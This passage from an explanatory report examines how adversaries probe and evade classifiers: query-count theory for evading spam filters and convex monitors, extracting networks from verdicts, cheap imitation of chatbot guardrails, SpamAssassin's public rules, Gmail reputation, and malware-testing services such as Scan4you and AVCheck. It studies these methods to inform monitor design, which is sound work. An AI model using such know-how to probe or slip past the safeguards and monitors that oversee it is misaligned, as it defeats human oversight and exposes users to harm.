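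At one test email per second, 9,000 queries take two and a half hours, 261,000 take three days and 6.5 million take 75 days. Lowd and Meek chose their algorithm because it was easy to analyse, and they expected someone who knew about spam to need far fewer queries. Their filters were unusually strict, flagging 10% of the legitimate email in the test set. A filter with a more tolerable false-positive rate would presumably have been easier to get past. The spammer didn't need to know which words to try either, since a random list of 1,000 words did about as well as the most frequent ones.

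The naive Bayes filter was harder to evade than the other, equally exposed filter because it relied less on a few heavily weighted words, so a spammer had to change more words to get past it. But this only multiplied the spammer's work by two or three at the median.

### When is the search provably hard?

Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to curved boundaries, as long as either the flagged inputs or the accepted ones form a convex region. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Many detectors of unusual behaviour meet this condition. For example, if a detector accepts everything within a certain distance of normal and flags the rest, its accepted region is a ball, which is convex.

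If the size of an evasion is the weighted sum of its changes to each feature, an adversary can always find one close to the minimum size with polynomially many queries. Suppose a monitor has 100 features and a convex flagged region, and the adversary initially knows the minimum only to within a factor of 1,000. By their formulas, the simplest algorithm gets within 1% of the minimum in at most 2,000 queries, and no algorithm can guarantee that in fewer than 100. If the accepted region is convex instead, their bound grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features, that is about 10 billion queries, which would put off most adversaries.

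Adversaries can evade a classifier without reconstructing its decision boundary, which would be much harder. *Learning convex bodies is hard* (2009) proves that approximating an unknown convex region from random points inside it can take a number of points that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of dimensions. A deterministic method that chooses which points to query still needs exponentially many queries. A company could therefore truthfully say that nobody can reconstruct its classifier, even while adversaries continue to evade it easily.

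Finding a cheap evasion can also be provably hard, depending on how the adversary measures cost. Changing one feature by 3 and another by 4 costs 7 if the changes add up, but only 5 if cost is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. Straight-line distance rewards disguises that spread small changes over many features, and there are vastly more of those to search through. For a convex flagged region and d features, Nelson and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least

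((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((d − 2)/2)

queries to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, that is more than 10^83. But if the adversary is content to pay twice the minimum, the formula gives only about 1.3 million. So the astronomical numbers protect against an adversary who insists on the best disguise, and much less against one who will take a mediocre disguise that works. They are also worst cases, and a particular monitor may be a good deal easier.

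Lowd and Meek give a stranger example, a classifier with yes-or-no features that accepts exactly two inputs. An adversary who knows one of them can only find the other by guessing, and with 100 features there are about 10^30 combinations to try. The classifier is essentially a password check. It withstands probing because it flags almost everything, which would be impractical for an email provider or a chatbot company.

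### Why scores leak more than verdicts

A verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a score with three decimal places can carry almost ten. In the example at the start of this section, a monitor that reported how far an input was from the threshold would reveal the threshold in one answer instead of ten.

The difference between seeing scores and seeing only verdicts matters more when there are many features. Most small changes to an email leave the verdict the same, so the spammer learns little from them, but almost any change to a feature the filter uses will change the score. A linear classifier with n features has n weights and one threshold. Each reported distance from the threshold is an equation in those n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 suitable answers determine the entire classifier, which means 1,001 answers for 1,000 words. With a list of that length, Lowd and Meek's spammer,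 who saw only verdicts, typically needed between 9,000 and 25,000 queries to find one good disguise.

Research on copying neural networks has found a similar gap. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that an adversary who sees only verdicts has strictly less information than one who sees raw scores, and progress on the verdict-only problem has been slower. In 2024, researchers published a polynomial-time method for recovering a network's weights from its raw scores. The first method that used only verdicts appeared the same year, but one step needed exponential time.

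Ito and colleagues have copied trained networks using only the networks' verdicts. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. But the networks were tiny, with about 14,000 weights each, and copying one took between 5 billion and 106 billion queries. At 1,000 queries per second, that would take between about two months and more than three years. The adversary also had to know the network's layout and be able to submit any numbers as input, which someone sending emails or chat messages cannot do.

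Deeper networks may be even harder to copy. A 2025 proposal for copying networks from their verdicts was supposed to run in polynomial time, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that it relied on seeing every neuron switch on and off. Some neurons rarely switch, and the number of queries needed to observe them switching grows exponentially with depth. They also propose a partial workaround that aims for a copy that behaves identically on nearly all inputs, which would usually be as useful to an adversary as an exact copy.

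### Rough copies and substitutes

Imitating a monitor's behaviour takes much less work than recovering its weights. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from labelled examples, an adversary can efficiently learn a close copy from its verdicts. The defender's learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal classifier of a given type for whatever labels it receives. If the labels are the monitor's own verdicts, the monitor is a classifier of that type that fits them perfectly, so a nearly optimal classifier will be a close copy of it. Vorobeychik and Li tested this by training spam filters on emails from the energy company Enron, then training imitations on the filters' verdicts. The results broadly followed the theory, and did so more closely for the better of the two learning algorithms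 they tried.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that the defender could learn efficiently in the first place, so it doesn't contradict the finding that convex regions are hard to learn. A more important limitation is that "close" means the copy agrees with the monitor on inputs like the ones used in training. Disguised spam may look quite different, so a copy that is right about 99% of ordinary mail could still be wrong about the messages that interest the spammer.

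An adversary can reduce the number of queries further by first training a substitute, or surrogate, for the same task without consulting the monitor. Tests on the substitute don't use up queries and the defender can't see them, so the adversary can query the monitor only with disguises that already look promising. If the monitor has a single threshold, a substitute that placed it between 0.6 and 0.7 would reduce ten queries to seven. If the monitor has thousands of features, the reduction can be very large, because the substitute suggests which features are worth changing. In the extreme case, the adversary needs no practice queries at all, as in Fenaux and colleagues' attacks on ordinary image classifiers.

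The evidence is thinner for large language models. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained imitations of the safeguards on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 from the chatbots' answers, for less than $85 in fees. The imitations were clearly weaker than the originals. On one set of jailbreak prompts, an automated judge gave ChatGPT a toxicity score of 0.025 and its best imitation 0.201. The paper also reports a match of over 92% with the originals' rules, but that figure comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical values, which is weak evidence about where a safeguard's boundary lies. The experiment shows that a rough imitation of a commercial safeguard is cheap to make, but these scores don't show how much it would help someone evade the original.

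### What a query count leaves out

Most of this theory assumes a monitor that never changes and always gives the same answer to the same question. If each verdict in the threshold example had a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time. Asking every question five times and going with the majority would raise that to about 92%, at the price of 50 queries. Noise of this kind slows the adversary without stopping them, and it also means wrong verdicts for honest users. Vorobeychik and Li studied a monitor that switches at random between two classifiers. If the two disagree on 4% of inputs and the monitor uses each half the time, even the best copy will be wrong about 2% of its verdicts. The more accurate both classifiers are, the less they can disagree, so the protection shrinks as the monitor improves. (Defenders have other ways of shaping their answers, including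 abstention, which a later section covers.)

Lowd and Meek wondered whether the knowledge needed to defeat a classifier today would "be of any use tomorrow", and their theorems don't answer that. It depends partly on how quickly an attacker can search. If a provider retrains its filter every week, a spammer who finishes searching in two and a half hours has most of the week left to send spam, while one who needs 75 days can't finish before the filter changes. It also depends on how far retraining moves the filter's decision boundary, which may not be very far.

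Queries also cost money, and calling their number "polynomial" doesn't show how much. At one cent each, 9,000 queries cost $90 and 261,000 cost $2,610. A professional spammer could easily pay $90. The larger sum might deter an individual, but a commercial testing service could spread it over many customers.

An adversary who queries the monitor also risks getting caught. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their adversary is not very covert, because the search starts from the input the adversary wants to get through and the queries make the intention easy to infer. They set this aside because they wanted to find the best possible attack, but a defender can watch for such patterns. Suppose each flagged query carries a 1% chance of losing the account, and the monitor flags half of a spammer's 9,000 queries. The spammer should expect to lose about 45 accounts, which is prohibitive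 if each one requires identification but only a nuisance if accounts can be opened automatically.

The theory also favors the adversary by assuming that they know which features the monitor uses and can query any combination of them. In practice, a query has to be an actual email or file, and Nelson and colleagues note that it is generally difficult to construct one with a desired set of features. For a classifier built on a language model, it isn't even obvious what the features would be.

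Finally, a low-cost evasion may no longer do any harm. The cost function is supposed to account for this, but in the spam experiment it counted only changed words, so an email with 34 of them was a decent result whether or not anyone would still have bought the product. A spammer can check the sales figures, but someone who has disguised a request for dangerous instructions may be unable to tell whether the chatbot's answer is correct, even after seeing that the monitor accepted the request. Finding out could take a laboratory and months of work, and further queries to the monitor would not help.

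## What happened to spam filters whose rules were published?

Any spammer can download SpamAssassin and read which features raise an email's spam score. Many of its rules are simple text patterns, including one that matches four misspellings of "Viagra". The developers released 25 versions between 2002 and 2010, and researchers have compared some of them with spam from the same years. This makes SpamAssassin a natural experiment in disclosure, but one without a control group, because nobody ran a secret version alongside the public one.

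### Six releases and two million spam messages

For *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran 2,223,353 spam messages through six releases of the filter, dating from October 2002 to June 2009. The messages dated from 1998 to 2010 and came from spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers switched off every rule that relied on outside information, such as blacklists of computers known to send spam, because they couldn't always get old copies of that information. Their results therefore cover only the rules about a message's own content and structure.

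For five of the six filter releases studied, the number of the release's new rules that an average spam message matched each year fell after the release came out. The exception was the newest release, which was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted to it.

They then worked out which release had the most rules matching each message. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. The developers evidently also saw that their rules were becoming outdated, since each of the five later releases dropped between 26% and 53% of the rules in the release before it.

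These averages combine tactics with very different results. Most tactics became less common after SpamAssassin began to detect them, but some hardly changed and others spread. The table gives five examples from Guerra and colleagues' lists.

| What the rule detects | Share of spam before the rule's release | Share afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invalid Outlook-style message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
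| HTML with no plain-text version | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name suggests a home connection | 1% | 7% |

Five of the ten tactics listed as surviving detection concern how the sending computer introduces itself to the receiving one. In those years spammers were moving to botnets, networks of hijacked computers, many of them ordinary home machines. A spammer who had thousands of these computers for free probably had little reason to give them up just because one filter could recognise them.

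Many spammers didn't adapt. Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. In one group, the two newest releases caught about 99% of the messages, while the older ones missed most of them. Yet this group made up almost half of all spam in 2010, three years after the first of those two releases. They suggest that some spammers relied on old software or still believed their old methods worked. They also found that in 2010 the newest release worked best on only 60% of spam. Older releases did better on the rest, so deleting an old rule may let old spam back in.

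Weighting each release's detection rates by the size of the four groups gives a rough estimate of how much the ageing mattered. On content alone, the 2002 release would have caught about 30% of the whole archive, and the 2009 release about 87%. The comparison favours the newer release because its developers had already seen most of that spam, but an administrator who never updated the filter would still have ended up with a poor one.

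### Would secret rules have aged too?

The decline after each release looks like spammers reacting to the published rules, and Guerra and colleagues mostly interpret it that way. Some decline would be likely even if nobody outside the project saw the rules, because rules written to match one year's spam usually match the next year's less well. The researchers note that every release except the oldest performed best on spam from the year before it came out, as one would expect if the developers built each version from the spam they had seen so far. Developers also tend to pick rules that match a lot of spam at the time. Some of those rules will describe patterns that are then at their most common, and they will match less spam later whether or not they are published.

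Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, studied a longer period of the same archive and found that its most common topic changed over the years from business news to software, adult products, medicines and several others. A rule that targets medicine ads will catch less spam once spammers switch to other products.

Their study also casts doubt on the most striking number in the earlier paper, the fall from 65% to under 30%. The archive had a spike in 2006, which its owner traced to a single spam trap that accepted mail for any address at its domain. He disabled the trap after 2006 because most of what it received duplicated other spam. If release 3.2.0 matched those duplicates well, disabling the trap could explain much of the fall even if spammers changed nothing. Guerra and colleagues did notice that 2006 was odd, because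 the 2009 release beat its predecessors on spam from several earlier years but not on spam from that year. The other releases' declines don't depend on this episode, so the general pattern holds, but the size of that one drop is unreliable.

The timing of some changes doesn't fit well with the idea that publication caused them. Pu and Webb's *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), the first large study of this kind, found that tricks using HTML formatting had been in slow decline since late 2003, and credited spam filters. Guerra and colleagues supported this by showing that SpamAssassin's rules against those tricks first appeared in a 2004 release. But that release can't have started a decline that began in 2003. Other filters may have caused it, or spammers may have seen the rules while they were being developed.

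Pu and Webb sorted the histories of individual SpamAssassin rules into three patterns. In "extinction", the share of spam matching the rule fell to zero or nearly zero. In "co-existence", spammers kept using the tactic despite the rule. "Complex" histories fluctuated a lot or mixed the other two patterns. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis in 2008 with 169,274 spam messages that had reached South African mail servers.

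| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existence | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

About half the rules went extinct in both studies, but Irwin and Friedman warn that differences between the studies severely limit the comparison. Pu and Webb hadn't published their method for classifying rules, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent one. Their method could count a rule as extinct if it had never matched many messages, or if it matched none in the final month. They had only about 3,400 messages a month, so a rule that matched one spam message in 3,400 had a 37% chance of matching nothing in a month of average size. They also used a newer version of SpamAssassin, which had kept only 383 of the older version's 795 tests. Neither study could determine why a rule stopped matching.

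### A year in public, or sixteen hours

The dated history of a single rule provides a cleaner test. In 2005, after SpamAssassin's developers discussed whether to keep rules secret, one of them, Justin Mason, published *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* on jmason.ie. It traces a rule that detected an unusual format for the marker separating the parts of an email. The rule matched 17.5% of the spam in the project's collection and none of the legitimate mail.

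A contributor proposed the rule on 15 May 2004, and the developers added it to their public code repository the next day. It reached ordinary users in mid-September, with release 3.0.0. The rule should have started to fail in late May if spammers were reading the repository, or in the autumn if they waited for releases.

Mason's graph shows that the rule worked about equally well throughout its four months in the repository. Its effectiveness fell a little after the release and then declined very slowly. In May 2005, a year after the rule became public, it still matched a good portion of spam.

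Mason chose this rule to show that "certain types of very successful rules" can last, so it may not be typical. He guessed that it lasted because many spammers used pirated mailing software and couldn't easily get updates, or because evading SpamAssassin wasn't worth the trouble when AOL had so many more potential victims.

By contrast, another contributor, Loren Wilton, wrote in a comment on Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* that a rule posted on the users' mailing list usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within some 16 hours and was almost useless within a week. A few rules were unaffected, and some recovered a little after several months. Wilton also said that people on the list could discuss how a rule worked without making it less effective, as long as nobody posted the rule itself.

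In both accounts, merely making a rule available did little damage. Mason's rule sat in a public repository for months, and Wilton found it "moderately strange" that anyone could download the project's rules with no apparent effect on the rules. One possible explanation is that a mailing list delivers a rule to its readers, who may include people who write spam software, and identifies it as one that currently works. A spammer has to look for a rule in the repository. Most spammers probably didn't bother, since the rules kept working even though SpamAssassin makes looking easy by listing the rules that a message matches.

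The rules may also have differed. Mason's rules detected a by-product of the spammers' software, which most spammers couldn't change until the software's developer released a new version. Wilton doesn't describe the posted rules, but if they matched particular wording, a spammer could have rewritten the message the same day.

Or the rules may have stopped working for reasons that had little to do with posting them. People tend to share a rule when a new wave of spam is filling their inboxes, and if the wave passes in a few days, the rule becomes useless anyway. Wilton's contrast with rules that people only discussed counts against this explanation only if the two sets of rules were otherwise similar. Wilton gives no list of rules, counts or dates, so the account is an experienced user's informal impression, despite its exact-looking figures.

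Mason's graph is better evidence than the report, but it covers only one rule, which Mason expected to do well. Other rules may have stopped working overnight, so the report shouldn't be dismissed.

### Why the project kept its rules public

Apache SpamAssassin's developers concede in *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* that publishing their rules helps spammers to some degree, and that some spammers, especially phishing gangs, follow the project closely. But they say that many don't. One rule looked for "My wife, Jody", a phrase from a 1990s chain letter. Years after the project published the rule, it was still catching new copies, because people who forward chain letters copy them word for word.

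A rule can also exploit something that is hard for spammers to change. Most spammers bought their software, so a rule that detected a quirk in it kept working until its author fixed the quirk and the customers upgraded. According to the developers, this could take several months, and many spammers kept using old versions for years.

Openness also improved the rules, because testing by other people often exposed weaknesses in a rule that looked excellent on one person's mail. This matters a great deal for false positives, because you can't tell from a small collection of legitimate email how a rule will treat everyone else's. Mason added that openness brought in new people. After giving a talk on spam analysis at a hacker conference in San Diego, he found that quite a few people had been doing similar work privately.

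For SpamAssassin's developers, the best evidence against secrecy involved AOL, then one of the largest email providers. Vipul's Razor, an open-source system, let users share fingerprints of the spam they received so that others could block the same messages. After Razor's release, the developers began to see spam with a countermeasure against such systems, and they assumed that spammers were responding to Razor and similar public projects. They later learned from the documentation for a piece of spam software that its makers had added the countermeasure to defeat a similar system at AOL, whose workings AOL had kept secret.

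The developers concluded that spammers had figured out AOL's system by trial and error, possibly by sending varied messages to their own test accounts. Such accounts would have given them the kind of query access that Lowd and Meek were modelling at about the same time. Nobody recorded how long AOL's system stayed secret. The secrecy may have helped the company for some months, but it did not stop spammers, who had a strong commercial reason to get through.

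In this episode, experienced developers saw spam change shortly after an open system appeared and wrongly concluded that its openness had caused the change. The declines that Guerra and colleagues measured could be misread in the same way. A tactic might disappear after a SpamAssassin release because AOL or Hotmail had started blocking it.

If spammers concentrated on AOL because the victims were there, then SpamAssassin's public rules lasted partly because few spammers cared about them, which makes its record less reassuring. The operator of a monitor that protects hundreds of millions of people can't count on that indifference, and should expect more adversaries to behave like the phishing gangs.

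Mason thought that information should stay secret if prosecutors needed it, because convicting a major spammer could do more good than any rule. He saw less value in secrets that would only give a few sites better filtering for a few months, because someone else might rediscover them, or spammers might change tactics anyway under pressure from another filter. He also saw some benefit in forcing the people who wrote spam software to keep rewriting it, since this made more work for them and annoyed their customers. He ended by mentioning other techniques, "but let's not talk about them here".

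His main answer to spammers' adaptation was to publish new rules faster. The six releases that Guerra and colleagues tested came between 9 and 29 months apart, which gave spammers ample time to adapt to each. The project was working on a program called sa-update, which would let users fetch new rules without waiting for a release. An installation that used it should have lost effectiveness more slowly than the frozen versions in the study. Faster updates help whether spammers changed in response to the old rules or for some other reason, because newer rules match current spam better.

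### What large email providers publish now

The largest providers publish some of their requirements in great detail and keep the rest of their decision logic secret. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists kinds of information that the filters use, including the characteristics of the sending computer's address and domain, whether bulk senders authenticate their mail, and what users do with it. It gives no weights or thresholds. It reports that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but it gives no false-positive rate, so the figure can't be compared with SpamAssassin's.

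The published requirements mostly concern the sender's identity and conduct. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require everyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts to set up authentication, which lets Gmail check that a message comes from the domain it claims. Anyone who sends about 5,000 messages in a day is permanently classed as a "bulk sender" and must meet stricter requirements, including an easy way to unsubscribe from marketing email. Google began enforcing these rules more strictly in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks them.

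Since May 2025, Microsoft has also required domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts to pass three forms of authentication, according to its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*. Its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains to rejected senders what they need to set up.

Providers lose very little by telling spammers about these requirements. A spammer can authenticate a domain as easily as a bank can, and recipients still won't want the spam. But authentication links the messages to an identity, which then builds up a history that providers call the sender's reputation.

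A sender's reputation is harder to fake than a message's content because it depends on how recipients react. Google asks bulk senders to keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. If 5,000 messages all reach inboxes, 15 complaints are enough to hit the upper limit. A spammer who knows the limit still has to keep complaints below that number. Rewording the message may get it past a content rule, but it won't stop recipients from complaining once they have read it. To meet the limit honestly, the spammer would have to send email that people want.

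SpamAssassin's developers relied on reputation too. They described some rules about how mail was delivered as "effectively unevadable", because spam software that sent mail through hijacked home computers always risked being listed on a public blocklist. That claim was too strong, because listing was not certain. But Guerra and colleagues had to switch off the blocklist rules, among others, so the complete filter may have stayed effective longer than the part they could test.

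Someone who takes over a respectable company's email account can still use its good reputation until complaints arrive. Reputation is also a poor guide to a sender with no history, who could be a spammer on a new domain or a new business. Google starts enforcing its requirements sooner for domains that are new to bulk sending, which puts some of the burden on honest newcomers.

Providers also have to decide how much to tell senders about their own standing. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* describes a four-level rating for each domain and sending address, from "Bad" to "High", along with the rate at which users report the sender's mail as spam. These figures are much less useful for probing than an instant score would be, because they usually take about a day to update and may be missing when a sender's volume is low. Google says it withholds low-volume data to protect users' privacy.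 A complaint rate of zero can also mean either that recipients are happy or that Gmail is putting so much of the mail in the spam folder that nobody sees it to complain.

In 2025 Google decided to withdraw the reputation ratings from Google Postmaster Tools (GPT). Spam Resource's *Google: Changes coming to GPT* (2025) reported that they would disappear on 30 September. Twilio's *Gmail to Retire Domain & IP Reputation in Postmaster Tools* repeated an industry rumour that the ratings had revealed too much about Gmail's internal scoring and helped spammers. Google gives different reasons. Its *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* says that most senders couldn't easily act on the ratings, that they were slow to reflect changes, and that they could mislead people because reputation is only one of many factors. Google still plans to retire the ratings, but has postponed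 doing so after feedback from senders. The rumour is plausible, but nothing Google has published supports it.

For one group of senders, Google now relies largely on identity and complaints instead of its usual filtering. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*, reported that American political committees could join a Verified Sender Program from 8 September 2026. Members' mail avoids Gmail's usual spam filtering if they meet verification and security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. The committees know the exact limit and know that Google can identify them if they exceed it.

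Spammers can still query the filter by opening a Gmail account and sending test messages to it, much as they may have done with AOL. But the verdict now depends on the sender as well as the content, so a test from one domain is a poor guide to how the filter would treat the same message from another. A handful of test messages also can't show how thousands of strangers will react. To find that out, the spammer has to send them the actual spam, and the resulting complaints count against the domain that sent it.

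## What happened when malware authors could test against virus scanners?

Someone who writes malicious software, or malware, can buy a virus scanner, install it on a spare computer, and test one file after another to see which ones it flags. A company that sells its scanner to the public can't easily prevent this, because its customers pay for those verdicts. Spammers had to send email to AOL to test its filter, but a malware author can disconnect the computer from the internet, so the scanner company never finds out about the tests.

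How much a tester can learn from a disconnected copy of a scanner depends on where the scanner gets its verdicts. A signature is a pattern taken from a known malicious file, and a heuristic is a more general rule about features that are suspicious in any file. The antivirus company sends both to the customer's computer, so both work offline. For a cloud verdict, the scanner sends details of the file to the company's servers and waits for an answer, so a tester can't get this verdict without contacting the company.

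The buyer of a scanner also has its signatures and heuristics, in whatever form the company ships them. Scrambling a classifier's logic may not protect it for long. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, Liang, Su and colleagues recovered most of the rules of a phishing filter that ran inside Google's Chrome browser in 2016, and all 100 phishing pages they then altered got past it. Most malware authors had little reason to take a scanner apart, though, because they could so easily test whether it detected their files.

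### Services that share files and services that don't

A malware author who doesn't know which scanner the victims use will want to test against dozens of them. VirusTotal, a website that checks an uploaded file with many scanners at once, makes this possible. *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, a 2018 paper from the antivirus vendor Trend Micro, explains that researchers and system administrators use such sites to check suspicious files, and that the sites share information with security companies. VirusTotal also stores every file, according to heise's *Operation Endgame*.

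Scanning sites that give scanner companies access to uploaded files are a bad place to test new malware. The malware author learns which scanners missed the file, but the companies that make those scanners can get the file and write a signature for it. If they are quick, the scan results will be out of date before the attack begins. Trend Micro notes that criminals generally avoid these sites.

Counter-antivirus services sold the same kind of verdict but promised customers that no antivirus company would see their files. Their operators installed dozens of ordinary commercial scanners and stopped them from reporting back. This was tedious, since an operator might have to maintain about 100 virtual machines (simulated computers) and keep every scanner up to date. Some gangs ran their own systems. Rove Digital, an Estonian group that made money from fraudulent clicks on advertisements, had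 one by 2009. Commercial services made this testing available to people who could not have built such a system themselves.

### The Scan4you case

Ruslans Bondars, a software developer in Riga, created Scan4you, one of the largest of these services, and ran it with his childhood friend Jurijs Martisevs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* dates the service from at least 2009 until 2016, but Trend Micro's servers received traffic from it until May 2017, around when the two men were arrested.

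A single scan cost 15 cents and returned verdicts from more than 35 scanners. A $30 monthly subscription allowed 100,000 scans, or 0.03 cents each. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer typically needed 261,000 queries against the harder of their two filters. That many scans would have taken three months' subscription, or $90. The comparison is loose because a virus scanner is not a linear spam filter, but the price of queries was clearly too low to deter anyone.

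The number of users is less certain. Prosecutors alleged at least 30,000 when they unsealed the indictment, according to The Washington Post's *Two charged with running hacking service used in ‘major computer intrusions’* (2017). Martisevs later pleaded guilty and agreed to a statement that the service had "thousands" of users and had scanned millions of malicious files. After Bondars's trial, the Justice Department wrote of "at least thousands of users". These figures are compatible, but a defendant has admitted only the vaguer one. Few of the users can have been regular subscribers, because Trend Micro estimated the service's income at about $15,000 a month in 2013, equivalent to 500 subscriptions.

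One customer used Scan4you to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States, along with about 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The breach cost one retailer about $292 million. According to The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S*, the hackers submitted variations of their code four times over two weeks in November 2013, then deployed it on the weekend after Thanksgiving. The four tests would have cost 60 cents at the single-scan price. Martisevs's plea documents don't name the retailer, but the date and description match the breach at Target.

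The hackers may have needed so few scans because each one returned dozens of verdicts and they were skilled enough to start with a version that few scanners would flag. They also needed only one working version, for one attack. Their first version might have worked just as well, so the case is better evidence that serious criminals valued the tests than that the tests made the theft possible.

Another Scan4you customer was developing Citadel, a malware toolkit. Criminals used it to infect over 11 million computers, and fraud losses exceeded $500 million. Scan4you let other programs submit files automatically, and Citadel's developer built this function into the toolkit, so buyers could test their own copies without visiting Scan4you's website. This in effect gave each buyer an oracle, which let even unskilled buyers behave like adaptive adversaries.

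A jury convicted Bondars in May 2018, and in September a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. This was among the longest sentences a US court had given for cybercrime, according to SecurityWeek's *Operator of Counter AV Service Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. The judge put the losses at $20.5 billion, but that figure does not show how much of the damage the same malware would have done without being tested against virus scanners.

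Bondars appealed, maintaining that he had built Scan4you for legitimate purposes. An anonymous scanner can have honest uses; a law firm, for example, might not want to upload a client's contract to a site that keeps every file. But the appeals court upheld the conviction. Its opinion, *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (Diaz, 2020), cited evidence of what the two men knew and intended. They had advertised on hacking forums, promoted other malware on their site and used the service to develop malware of their own.

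### The tests that Trend Micro could see

Scan4you's promise of secrecy was partly false. In the summer of 2012, Trend Micro's researchers noticed that someone in Latvia was checking whether the company's servers already blocked certain web addresses. Minutes later, criminals would use those addresses to spread malware. The checks came from Scan4you, which had recently begun testing web addresses as well as files.

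Scan4you could usually test files in private because the scanners ran on its own machines. To get Trend Micro's verdicts on web addresses, however, it had to query Trend Micro's servers, so the company could see every address that Scan4you's customers tested, including malicious ones it had not encountered before. Trend Micro logged these requests for years and began sharing information with the FBI in 2014. Scan4you's operators apparently never warned their customers about this, although a rival service with a similar arrangement warned its own.

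The website's customers were thus visible when they tested an address but not when they tested a file. Trend Micro had a commercial interest in telling this story, but the FBI agent on the case conceded at trial that he "may have" relied on its information.

### The seizure of AVCheck

AVCheck was one of the largest counter-antivirus services by 2025. On 27 May that year, US authorities, working with the Dutch and Finnish police, seized its domain and three others used to sell "crypting". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* defines crypting as using software to make malware difficult for antivirus programs to detect. Customers could buy crypting from one site and test the result on AVCheck. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reported that criminals had used the sites for more than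 a decade, and that the FBI had linked one of the crypting sites to the Ryuk ransomware gang and to at least 37 other investigations.

Besides shutting down AVCheck, investigators made undercover purchases and put up a fake login page to confront and warn its users. Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* reported that the investigation had produced key evidence about the people who ran and used the service. In January 2026, Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on suspicion of operating it. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reported that he had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure. These police actions make private testing riskier for customers, who have to trust that the operator is discreet and isn't working with the police.

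Some of AVCheck's users seem to have moved to other services after it was seized. The security company eSentire observed this shift and listed five alternatives, but didn't estimate how many people had moved. One of the five was already advertising on a hacking forum two weeks before AVCheck closed, so some of its customers may have joined before the closure.

Trend Micro had reached a different conclusion after Scan4you closed in 2017. It counted the web addresses that customers of the main surviving rival were testing, and the number stayed roughly flat in May and June. The company inferred that most of Scan4you's users had stopped using such services altogether. However, its measurements cover one rival for a few weeks and leave out anyone who tested only files or set up a private system. The two observations could both be right if casual customers give up when a service closes and committed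 ones look for another. Closing a service would then most hinder the people least able to replace it. That would still be useful, since Trend Micro thought such services helped beginners move up in cybercrime.

The wider trade survived. In August 2026, Antipov reported in *$500 в неделю — и антивирус ничего не найдет* ("$500 a week and the antivirus will find nothing") that underground sellers were offering subscriptions to regularly updated disguises for malware.

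### What does the market prove?

Criminals paid for private verdicts for at least sixteen years, so they must have valued them, but we can't infer how much from the price. Scan4you was cheap because one set of scanners could serve thousands of people, and hackers about to steal 40 million card numbers would presumably have paid far more than 60 cents.

The newer subscriptions are more informative, because a criminal would need to buy a disguise only once if it worked indefinitely. The people who sell and buy regular updates expect scanners to catch up with each version. Testing therefore seems to delay detection more than prevent it. A delay may be all an attacker needs, as a few weeks were enough for the thieves in the 2013 breach.

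Meanwhile, scanners have continued to catch most of the malware that testing laboratories give them. According to its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory, first scans each malicious file without an internet connection and then with one. If the scanner still misses the file, the laboratory runs it with internet access so that the product can detect it by its behavior. In a MalwareTips forum discussion titled *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026*, a contributor compared Panda's results across these stages. The last column of the table converts the percentages into files missed.

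| Stage of the test | Stopped by this stage | Missed per 10,000 files |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scan without internet | 56.1% | 4,390 |
| Scan with internet | 88.2% | 1,180 |
| File run with internet | 99.17% | 83 |

Panda is only one product, and others may depend less on their makers' servers. Another laboratory's results suggest the same thing, but less clearly. AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025) covers 15 products and 401 malware samples hosted on the web, and reports that the products blocked an average of 100% of the samples. It also lists 61% stopped before launch and 25% after, but these add up to only 86%, so the split is hard to interpret.

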